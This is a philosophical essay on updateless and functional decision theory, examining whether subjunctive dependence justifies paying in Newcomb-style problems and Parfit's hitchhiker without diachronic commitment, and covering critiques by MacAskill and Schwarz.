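# Subjunctive dependence as a synchronic justification for updateless policy choice

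## The decision problems, the theories and the idea of a momentary agent

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should do what is best by the probabilities she held before she took her observations into account. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) defends a closely related theory of the same name (FDT), under which an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that has the best results across everything that depends on that output. People who follow either theory will sometimes pay for a benefit they already have and can no longer lose, because agents who predictably pay are the ones who get the benefit.

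Paying when one has nothing to gain looks from outside like keeping a promise to oneself, and many philosophers doubt that an old resolution can bind a person in that position. According to one defence of UDT and FDT, the agent has a reason to pay at the moment of paying that doesn't rest on any promise. Her choice and an earlier prediction of it both vary with the output of one procedure, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The dispute centres on a few imaginary cases, in all of which dollars stand for how much the agent cares about an outcome.

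### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99 per cent accuracy put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. She has since gone away. The agent can take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

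Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. The agent cannot now change what is in B, so whatever probability q she gives to B's being full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q to her and two-boxing is worth 1,000 more. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Given that she one-boxes, B is 99 per cent likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 990,000. Given that she two-boxes, B is only 1 per cent likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 11,000, including the sure 1,000, and an evidential decision theorist therefore one-boxes.

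Under both theories, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability on the supposition that she performs the act, adds up the products, and picks the act with the largest sum. The theories differ in how this probability is defined. EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given her observations and the act. CDT uses the probability the outcome would have if an outside intervention set her act and left alone everything that the act does not cause.

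The fact that EDT makes people rich in Newcomb's problem is not enough reason to accept it. Suppose a lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, in 99 per cent of cases, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000. Under EDT she abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does not improve her health. Under CDT she smokes, which most people think is the right choice in this case.

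In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1,000,000. If both defect, each gets 1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets 1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting adds 1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons likewise, so each gets 1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because her own cooperation is strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin in the predictor's place, and the payoffs in the two problems are the same.

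### When the agent can see the result

EDT loses its advantage once the agent knows what the other party has done. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the 1,000 in A.

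Before looking she had some probability for B's being full. This is her prior, the probabilities by which she judges her options before a given observation comes into account. When she sees the money she conditions (or updates) on what she sees. She drops every possibility in which B is empty and scales up the rest in proportion, so that her new probability for any claim H equals her old probability for H given the evidence E:

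P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

The agent is now certain that B is full. Taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, taking only B yields 1,000,000, and there is nothing more to learn about the predictor. Evidential and causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes.

She could instead have compared policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation she might make, for instance "leave A if B is full, take A if B is empty". Before she saw anything, the predictor responded to one part of her policy, the action it assigns to seeing two full boxes. An agent who compares whole policies using her prior will notice that this part affects how likely she is to see a full box, but an agent who conditions on her observation before comparing acts cannot take this into account.

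Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more emotional setting. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw 1,000 dollars there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing 1,000,000 dollars. Once she is safe in the city, should she pay? Under causal decision theory, paying gains her nothing. Under evidential decision theory, paying would only be bad news, because she already knows she is safe and would learn only that she was 1,000 dollars poorer. If she foresees in the desert that she will not pay, she cannot honestly say that she will, and the driver leaves her there.

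The payoffs of the four problems correspond as follows. "Trusted" means that the predictor, the driver or the twin has done what suits an agent who performs the costly act.

| Problem | Costly act | Trusted, and performs it | Trusted, and does not | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | leave box A | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 if she leaves A, 1,000 if she takes it |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 0 if she cooperates, 1,000 if she defects |
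| Transparent Newcomb | leave box A on seeing B full | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 (she takes A) |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | pay the driver | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000,000 |

Adding 1,001,000 to each figure in the hitchhiker's row gives the row for transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this because many people who would pay the driver would also take the extra 1,000 from box A, and it is hard to see what could justify treating the two cases differently. Perhaps people do so out of gratitude to the driver, which is a further thing to care about that the problem as stated leaves out.

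### What a commitment would do

Suppose the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, for both payers and non-payers. In the desert, a hitchhiker who is going to pay can expect 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990, while one who is not going to pay can expect 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000. Being a payer is therefore worth 979,010 dollars more than being a non-payer when she is in the desert, but once she reaches the city, paying is worth 1,000 dollars less than not paying. Her preferences stay the same throughout, with life first and money second, and only her knowledge changes.

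A commitment, meaning an earlier act or state that fixes what she does later, would close the gap. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* quotes an example from Joe Carlsmith, who imagines rigging up a bomb in the desert that will blow off his arm if he doesn't pay in the city. With the bomb in place, even a causal decision theorist gladly pays. She would also bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem, provided she could do it before the prediction. But she would turn down a device that bound her to give up smoking in the lesion case, since it would do nothing about the lesion. So whether she wants to bind herself is a fair guide to whether a prediction of her act affects her prospects.

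Using a bomb to enforce a commitment is expensive, though, and the agent has to foresee the problem. An evidential decision theorist facing transparent Newcomb would pay for a blindfold to avoid learning the fact that will lead her to take both boxes, which seems an odd purchase for a rational person. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if committing oneself is rational, then so is predictably acting as though one had. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want at one time to stop herself from doing what will be rational at another. Yudkowsky and Soares's inference also needs support, because the benefit of being bound in the desert doesn't by itself explain why an agent who was never bound should act in the city as if she had been.

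### Resolute choice

On Edward McClennen and David Gauthier's view, known as resolute choice, a plan that an agent did well to adopt gives her reason to carry it out when the time comes, even if another act would then serve her better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses their argument in connection with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You keep the money whether or not you drink, so by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, which makes the intention hard to form. Gauthier and McClennen reply that being rational means acting on the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, and that always picking the best act of the moment serves them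 badly here. Since people who stick to good plans get the million, they conclude that someone who has planned to drink ought to drink.

The hitchhiker can reason in the same way and pay. Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen argues for plans the agent can defend both when she makes them and when she carries them out, because coordination over time saves resources that she values at both times. He does not ask the later self to obey blindly. Once in the city, the hitchhiker is certainly glad to have been someone the driver believed, but it is less clear that this justifies paying now, since keeping the money would not undo the rescue.

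The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the usual objection to resolute choice, using the example of Ulysses sailing past the sirens. A naive Ulysses plans to listen and sail on, and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will want to stay, treats this as a fact about the world, and has his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute chooser would stick at every later point to the strategy that was best at the outset, but it is hard to understand what that could mean. If she cares enough about honouring her plans, that concern is one of her present preferences, so she is not choosing against them. If she does not care, or cares too little, she is doing what she prefers, all things considered, not to do.

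### The agent at a single moment

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Brian Hedden holds that the attitudes an agent ought to have at one time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times. A time-slice is the agent at that one time, with only the beliefs, preferences and evidence she has then. He also holds that she should treat her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes exactly as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, her past still matters, but only through its effects on her present mind.

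Hedden's first argument starts from puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and produces perfect duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence alone, without settling which of them, if either, is the original woman. His second argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental states. In one example, a traveller reaches a city by a mountain road. If a fair coin had landed the other way, she would have come by sea, and the guardians would have replaced her memories with false ones of the mountains. On the road she is rightly certain of where she is. Once she is inside the city, Hedden argues, her confidence that she came by the mountains should drop to one half, even though she has learned nothing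 new and conditioning would leave her certain.

That paper by Hedden is about belief, but the view extends readily to action. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, states it in general terms. A synchronic norm concerns how an agent ought to be at one time, and a diachronic norm how an agent ought to be across times. A diachronic norm is irreducible if someone can break it while meeting every synchronic norm at every moment. Time-slice rationality is the view that no diachronic norms are irreducible. Sarah Moss has described a general movement among philosophers toward this view, and she reads even conditioning as a rule about a single time. Much of decision theory was already close to this view. According to Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time*, the most popular view of sequences of choices is that an agent should treat her future self as she would a different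 agent.

Diachronic norms come in two forms, and Hedden rejects both. A narrow-scope norm has the form "if you are in state S1 at the earlier time, then you ought to be in state S2 at the later one". Applied to the hitchhiker, it would mean that if she resolved in the desert to pay, she ought to pay in the city, whether or not the resolution was sensible. A wide-scope norm forbids only the combination of resolving to pay and then refusing, so she could satisfy it either by paying or by never having made the resolution. This version does not treat the earlier state as fixing what is right later, but that makes little difference to the agent in the city. She can no longer change whether she resolved to pay, so if she did, paying is the only way left to comply.

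Without such norms, you can sometimes be led into a sure loss. Suppose your probability for E is 0.5 and your probability for H given E is 0.75, but if you learn E, your probability for H will be 0.65 instead of the 0.75 that conditioning would give. A bookmaker can offer you bets before and after you learn whether E is true. Each bet is fair by your probabilities at the time, with a cent added in your favor, but together they lose you 5 dollars whatever happens. Defenders of conditioning take this to prove that your way of updating is irrational. Hedden answers that the bookmaker has set up a prisoner's dilemma between your earlier and later selves. Each self expects to do better by accepting her bets, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither had accepted. Nobody infers from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma that one of the prisoners must be irrational, and Hedden thinks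 the same holds for the two selves.

Treating a later self as another person does not by itself settle how one ought to treat her, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the comparison against paying the driver. The twin prisoner's dilemma also involves two separate parties with no promise between them, and it is still disputed whether each has reason to cooperate simply because of how the other reasons.

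Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, compares Hedden's argument for time-slice rationality with Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because it moves at no single instant. Podgorski argues that reasoning, like motion, takes time, and that norms may govern the whole process. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, allows that such norms may exist as long as they derive from synchronic ones. Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, objects that without diachronic norms, a person could discard unwelcome evidence without being irrational, and someone whose beliefs changed at random every minute but were coherent at each instant would count as ideally rational.

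Doody leaves open who is right and asks why diachronic norms seem to exist even if they do not. A person who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back looks foolish. Doody explains that social creatures like us want to be able to tell flattering and plausible stories about ourselves, and this person has passed up an easy chance to hide a change of heart. Because the person has this wish at the time of choice, it can make consistency rational without a diachronic norm. The wish might lead some hitchhikers to pay, but it gives no reason to pay to an agent who cares only about her life and her money.

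Such an agent, considered only at the moment when she stands in the city with the cash in her hand, has no bomb on her arm. If Hedden is right, no resolution binds her either, and DiGiovanni warns that people may mistake their intentions for commitments when they could still have decided otherwise. She does have her present beliefs, preferences and evidence, and she knows that a very good judge of character predicted what she is about to do. The question is whether these are enough to lead her to the same choice as the committed agent.

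## The argument that controlling an algorithm makes commitment unnecessary

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent can reach the choice a committed agent would make from her present beliefs, preferences and evidence alone. They write that someone who follows FDT needs no binding precommitments and can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Their claim rests on the view that when an agent decides, she carries out a decision function, a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Any physical event that computes this function is an instance of it, including her own deliberation and perhaps a predictor's model of her.

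The argument has six steps:

1. In deciding, an agent settles the output of her decision function.
2. An accurate predictor has computed that function, or a good model of it.
3. A function returns the same output for the same input, wherever and whenever something computes it.
4. So the agent, in deciding now, settles the prediction too.
5. She should choose the output that has the best total results, counting everything that varies with it.
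6. The output she chooses in this way is the one she would have committed herself to beforehand.

Step 3 is true of any function. Step 2 is an assumption about the predictor, and it is hard to say how similar a model must be to count as computing the same function. The more contentious claims are that deciding settles a function's output (step 1) and that the agent thereby settles something in the past (step 4).

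### Subjunctive dependence and the definition of FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, possibly of different designs, that both compute 6288 + 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, although no signal passes between them. A cosmic ray might have upset one of the circuits, but an occasional error only weakens the connection.

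Calculators can agree without a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but two on different sides of the universe would also agree, even if humans built one, aliens built the other, and each species had discovered arithmetic independently. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink.

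FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence, which has the agent imagine a different act and change only its effects. An agent who follows FDT imagines a different output of her decision function and changes everything that subjunctively depends on it, which can include earlier events.

Yudkowsky and Soares also put the contrast in terms of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "the" is one type, and each occurrence of it on this page is a token. A causal decision theorist intervenes on a token, her own act on this occasion, while a functional decision theorist intervenes on the type, of which her act and the predictor's forecast are both tokens. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares condense this into the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

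In symbols, an agent with observations x picks the act a that maximizes one of these expected values:

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is how much she values the outcome, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph with arrows showing what depends on what. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, she sets one variable by hand, recalculates everything she can reach by following the arrows out of it, and leaves the rest alone. The two formulas differ in which variable she sets and in where they put her observations. The second difference matters only once she has seen what the predictor did.

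### Dai's program

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) presents a similar idea by asking the reader to imagine being an AI, or more exactly its decision algorithm. The AI has access to its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

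Most immediately, any program that calls S on X receives Y. If the AI knows how such a program works, it can trace what the program does next. Dai calls these the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences, which extend to programs that never call S but call other code that always returns the same output as S, or, say, the first bit of that output. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S running somewhere inside it. The AI looks for every place where the universe calls S on X and picks the output that gives the best overall run.

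Dai does not write out Newcomb's problem in the post, but with a perfect predictor it would take four lines:

```
prediction = S(X)
box_B = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
action = S(X)
payoff = box_B + (1000 if action == "two boxes" else 0)
```

S appears twice, but there is only one output to choose. If S returns "one box" on X, the payoff is 1,000,000, and if it returns "two boxes", the payoff is 1,000. A payoff of 1,001,000 would require S to return different strings in the first and third lines, which a deterministic program cannot do on the same input. The first line runs before the third, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

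Dai dismisses "run S" as an answer to the question of how to choose, on the grounds that we want to know what S should be in the first place. That is a question for S's designer, so it fits poorly with a defence that is supposed to work at a single moment. A designer who writes S before the prediction has ordinary causal reasons to write a program that takes one box, and one participant in the discussion under the post proposes that the program simply do what its creator would want. This would bring commitment back in, with the programmer in place of the hitchhiker's earlier self. The argument needs a question that S can consider while it is running, after it has received X. Dai's procedure allows the question to be read this way, since the search through the universe for calls to S begins only when the input arrives.

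### Newcomb's problem at 99 per cent accuracy

Suppose that an agent who has never heard of Newcomb's problem finds herself in front of the two boxes. She believes that the predictor forecast her choice by modelling how she decides, and that such forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time. In her graph, one arrow runs from the output of her decision function to her act and another runs from it to the prediction, which in turn determines what is in box B. She sets the output to each of its possible values and works out what follows:

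One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So she takes one box. An evidential decision theorist arrives at the same figures by treating her act as evidence about the box. The difference between the two methods shows in the smoking lesion case, where the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning. No arrow runs from the output of the agent's function to the cancer, so the probability of cancer is the same whichever output she imagines. Smoking therefore comes out 1,000 ahead, and the functional decision theorist smokes.

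The predictor does not need to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability r whichever choice the agent makes, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r, so one-boxing is better whenever r is above 0.5005. But r has to measure how far the prediction depends on the output of the agent's function. If a predictor were right 99 per cent of the time by using a trait that has no bearing on how people decide, the case would be like the lesion case, and the agent should take both boxes.

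An agent who has followed this reasoning can foresee that she will take one box, so she becomes 99 per cent confident that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to change her mind at the last moment and take both. For her to take both, her decision function would have to return "two boxes", and in that case box B is probably empty, because the function that the predictor modelled includes any second thoughts.

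### Where commitment drops out

A time-slice could carry out this whole calculation. She needs to believe that someone modelled her earlier, but she holds that belief now, on present evidence, and would use it in the same way if it were about a stranger. She consults the preferences she has now. She had no plan before she saw the boxes, and she does not rely on a later self to carry anything out.

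Commitment comes in only at step 6, and the agent's reasons for taking one box are complete without it. Step 6 is true in Newcomb's problem, where even a causal decision theorist would commit to one-boxing if she could do so before the prediction. If steps 1 to 5 hold, they also provide the support that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from commitment lacked, because they give the agent a reason to act that does not depend on her having wanted to commit beforehand.

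The argument from commitment and the argument from controlling an algorithm are easy to confuse because they usually recommend the same acts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, separates them with a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins are perfect copies of one deterministic program, in distant rooms with identical inputs. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one writes on its board appears on the other's. Carlsmith thinks defecting here is crazy. He stresses that his argument is directly about what will happen, not about whether it would be good to be the cooperating type or to have committed to cooperating, and that it would work equally well before or after the copying. He also points out that one can recommend cooperation and one-boxing without claiming to control distant or past events, on the grounds that one would have wanted to commit to both. Anyone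 who argues this way still has to explain why a past wish should count now, which is the difficulty that resolute choice ran into.

The arguments lead to different choices when the chance to commit arrives too late. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute dialogue between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, gives an example. A researcher has obtained the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to have it stopped. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides.

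An AI that follows CDT sees no point in modifying itself to refuse, since nothing it does now can affect code that the researcher already has. The researcher foresees that it will pay and releases the virus, and the AI pays. An AI that follows FDT treats its decision and the researcher's prediction as outputs of the same function, so it refuses to pay, and if the researcher predicts well, he never releases the virus. Soares concludes that a causal decision theorist would agree to act like a functional one only in problems that begin in her future. The argument from controlling an algorithm also applies to problems that have already begun. As Levinstein and Soares put it, subjunctive dependence in such cases is "not time sensitive", and the prediction might even have come before the agent was born.

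### Can anyone control a function?

One objection is that the output of a function on a given input is a mathematical fact, and nobody controls mathematical facts. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which presents an earlier version of the theory, discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem by the science writer Martin Gardner that illustrates the objection. Box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent gets the million if the number is prime, but cannot test whether it is. The predictor chose a prime if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. Gardner says the agent obviously cannot turn a prime into a composite number by an act of will. Even if we could control a function's output, the prediction is in the past, which most people think nobody can control.

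Yudkowsky agrees that nothing we do can change whether a number is prime, and adds that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. An egg changes if it is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight, but a decision only ever has one value, and if the world is deterministic, that value was fixed long ago. He therefore proposes that we speak of agents determining outcomes instead of changing them, since an agent can determine even an outcome that was already fixed. In Gardner's case, moreover, the agent doesn't have to make any number prime, because the predictor's choice of which number to write down depends on her decision function.

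Yudkowsky and Soares develop this into an argument from parity. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, but causal decision theorists still advise her to imagine performing several and pick the one with the best effects. Similarly, a function can have only one output on a given input, but functional decision theorists advise her to imagine several and pick the best. They argue that any principled objection to her controlling the type would equally show that she doesn't control the token. Soares tells his correspondent that every deterministic algorithm that reasons about what to do must consider impossible scenarios, so the only question is which ones to consider.

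Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the puzzle about control can't help us decide between the theories. That is enough to answer a causal decision theorist who dismisses FDT as a delusion, but it doesn't establish step 4, which makes the stronger claim that the agent does settle the prediction. Someone could accept that both kinds of control are equally puzzling and infer that neither is real, or that we understand neither.

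Carlsmith's more ambitious argument reverses a classic case against free will. According to that case, the past and the laws of nature allow only one act, so being free to act otherwise would require being free to choose the past or the laws, which nobody is. As a compatibilist, Carlsmith thinks people can be free in a deterministic world. He argues that since the agent is free to do either thing, and only one of them fits the past and the laws, she is in some sense free to choose the past or the laws. But another compatibilist could accept that the past would have been different if the agent had acted differently, and still deny that the agent has any power over it.

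The two kinds of control also differ in whether the alternatives considered are logically possible. When a causal decision theorist imagines her hand reaching for the other box while her decision function stays the same, she is imagining a malfunction, which is unlikely but consistent, like a broken calculator displaying 3159 for 6288 + 1048. A functional decision theorist has to evaluate a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for the sum itself to be 3159.

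In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observes that if two deterministic twins are known to defect, we can prove both "if you had cooperated, your twin would have cooperated" and "if you had cooperated, your twin would have defected". The argument needs the first conditional to be true and the second false, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet has a full theory that gives this result. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise admit that their formula has shakier foundations than the causal one. Pearl explained how to discover causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence in general.

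They regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if some unproved conjecture is false. The comparison suits an agent who has not yet decided. As Yudkowsky stresses, she doesn't know which of the outputs she imagines is impossible, so she can treat them all as open. But a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true is asking what is the case if it turns out to be false, which is much closer to the evidential decision theorist's question than to the causal one. To avoid EDT's mistake about smoking, FDT needs hypotheticals that do more than record what the agent would infer from learning her own output.

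The better argument for step 4 is that the alternative is odd. When a causal decision theorist facing a perfect predictor considers taking the other option, she imagines that the predictor is wrong this once, though she knows it never is. She therefore weighs four outcomes when only two can occur. This gives her a reason to let the prediction vary with her choice when she compares her options, and she can accept that reason without deciding what control is.

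It does not follow that her present deliberation controls the earlier prediction, because the relation between them is symmetrical. Carlsmith says that your copy is your puppet and that you are equally his. By the same reasoning, if the agent controls the predictor's model because both compute one function, the model controls her. The way out is to say that neither instance controls the other and that the function fixes both. But the argument then depends on step 1, which says that the agent, in deciding, settles what the function returns and not merely what happens in one place where it is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares say they introduce the function only to simplify the exposition and take no position on what sort of thing it is. A critic can grant that the two computations will match and still insist that the agent is the person standing in front of the boxes, who settles only the output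 of her own computation.

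## Deciding which predictions count as computing the same algorithm

To use the argument from controlling an algorithm, an agent has to know which earlier events depend on her present choice. By steps 2 and 3, an accurate predictor has computed her decision function or a good model of it, and a function always returns the same output for the same input. How the predictor works determines whether this connects her choice to the prediction.

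### Five ways of predicting

An exact copy is the easiest case. If the agent's twin runs the same deterministic program on the same input, the twin computes the same function as she does and must return the same output. The input matters because a program can cooperate in a room with a blue door and defect in a room with a red one. If the twins' rooms differ in this way, step 3 doesn't guarantee that their choices will match. Real twins always see slightly different things, so the argument also has to assume that these differences don't affect the choice.

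A detailed simulation satisfies step 2 as well as a copy does, but the predictor has to show it what the agent will later see. If the agent can tell whether she is in the simulation, she could take one box there and two boxes in reality. The prediction would then be wrong even if the simulation were perfect, because the simulation ran the agent's function on a different input.

Now suppose the predictor never runs the program, but reads the agent's source code and proves that it returns "one box" in this problem. She hasn't carried out the function's steps, so step 2, taken literally, fails. But a valid proof from true premises can't have a false conclusion, so she could not have proved this about a program that returns "two boxes". Dai's logical consequences cover such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for them too, granting that the predictor is not literally implementing the agent's function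 and counting a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as well as a computer simulation, as representations of the agent. Steps 2 and 3 therefore need widening to include any prediction that follows from what the function returns, even if the same computation doesn't happen twice.

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker has only a rough psychological model. She might think that people who look her in the eye and worry about their debts usually pay. Her model is a different function from the hitchhiker's, and step 3 does not guarantee that different functions will agree. They may agree most of the time, but the hitchhiker has to learn this from experience, because it depends on what people are like and how skilled the driver is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it.

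We can calculate how weak it may become in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that with probability s the forecast comes from a model that matches the agent's function. Otherwise it comes from something unrelated to how she decides, and box B is full with probability t whichever output she chooses. Her options are worth:

One box: 1,000,000 × (s + (1 − s)t)

Two boxes: 1,000,000 × (1 − s)t + 1,000

The difference is 1,000,000s − 1,000, so she should take one box whenever s is above 0.001. In general, s has to exceed the cost of the act divided by the gain from being predicted to do it. For example, if a full box B held only $10,000, s would have to be above 0.1.

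The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a predictor who knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English. Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Step 2 fails here because nobody has modelled the agent's reasoning, so a functional decision theorist treats the match between prediction and choice as a mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill adds predictors who go by the agent's past behaviour, or who paint the transparent box her favourite colour so that she'll struggle to leave it behind. He argues that most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that was supposed to motivate it. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to him that a defender could accept this result, but MacAskill thinks the case for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor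 made the prediction.

This is less of a problem if the agent knows the predictor's method. A Scot who knows that the predictor went by nationality alone can be confident that box B is full, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Even an evidential decision theorist would then take both boxes. If she doesn't know the method, she can allow for the possibility that the predictor modelled her reasoning. If she thinks this is 1 per cent likely, then s is 0.01 and the expected payoff from one-boxing is 9,000 higher. Predictions from past behaviour are harder to classify. If she faced the same problem last week, her choice then may have been an output of the same function she is computing now. A forecast based on that choice would then depend on her present output.

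MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. In his example, a physical process, like the lesion, gives people a tendency to one-box and also determines whether there is money in box B. An agent who follows FDT takes both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a person modelling her, a tiny physical change must at some point flip the recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible. But if s rises gradually, so does the relative value of one-boxing. The recommendation flips where the two options are equally good, so the choice matters little there. A causal decision theorist also changes her mind abruptly when the chance that an act will have some effect passes a threshold. This defence assumes that s has a value, or at least that the agent can estimate it sensibly.

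### Whether a process computes a function

MacAskill's more basic objection is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks that only our interpretation could settle which it is. If so, a predictor who simulates the agent runs her algorithm under one interpretation and a different algorithm under another, and FDT gives no definite advice even in the cases that suit it best.

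The calculator example alone doesn't show this, because anyone who sees one display can work out the other, whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, if a predictor wrote her forecasts in a code in which "two" means one box, the million would still be in box B exactly when the agent's function returns "one box".

The objection is harder to answer for processes that nobody built to model anything. Most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and MacAskill points out that there can be many such mappings. Suppose some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. When she imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too, and this would change the value of her options for a reason that has nothing to do with her choice.

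One could respond by accepting only mappings that still work when the input changes. After the fact, we could pair each state of last year's economy with a step in her reasoning, but we couldn't use the pairing to find out what she would do if box A held twice as much. A good simulation would give the right answer. This test involves nothing impossible, since the same function can take different inputs. It leaves open how closely two processes must match and over what range of inputs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of algorithmic similarity.

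A more pragmatic version of FDT needs no definition of sameness. The agent follows CDT's recommendation unless she has good evidence that something in the world mirrors her decision and she can gain by acting on this. To gather evidence, she might compare two pieces of code, feed both processes unusual inputs to see whether their outputs differ, or run randomized trials to check whether the predictor's record rests on a superficial trait. She then weights her options by the probability that the match is real, as in the calculation with s. The US economy does not count because nobody has found evidence of a match that she could use.

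The pragmatic version is roughly how sensible people already decide whether somebody can read them. Its drawback is that what the agent ought to do depends partly on which matches she can find, so two agents facing the same predictor could choose differently without either making a mistake. It also assumes that where there is a match, choosing one output amounts to choosing both. This is step 4, the claim that she settles the prediction by deciding now, so the pragmatic version applies step 4 without giving any support for it.

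### Supposing that a function returned something else

Even if we agreed on which events are instances of the agent's function, the agent would still have to evaluate counterpossibles to compare her options, because the function has only one output for the input she has received.

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that anyone has a good model of how to reason from false suppositions about what FDT recommends. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who supposed that FDT recommends two boxes when it doesn't could conclude that box B would contain a round square.

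She might try to stop reasoning before she reaches the contradictions. While she supposes the false output, she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies that the output is false. She is then certain of some claims but not of what they imply, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their theory can use a representation theorem by James Joyce, according to which anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected value. But the theorem assumes that degrees of belief still obey the laws of probability under a supposition.

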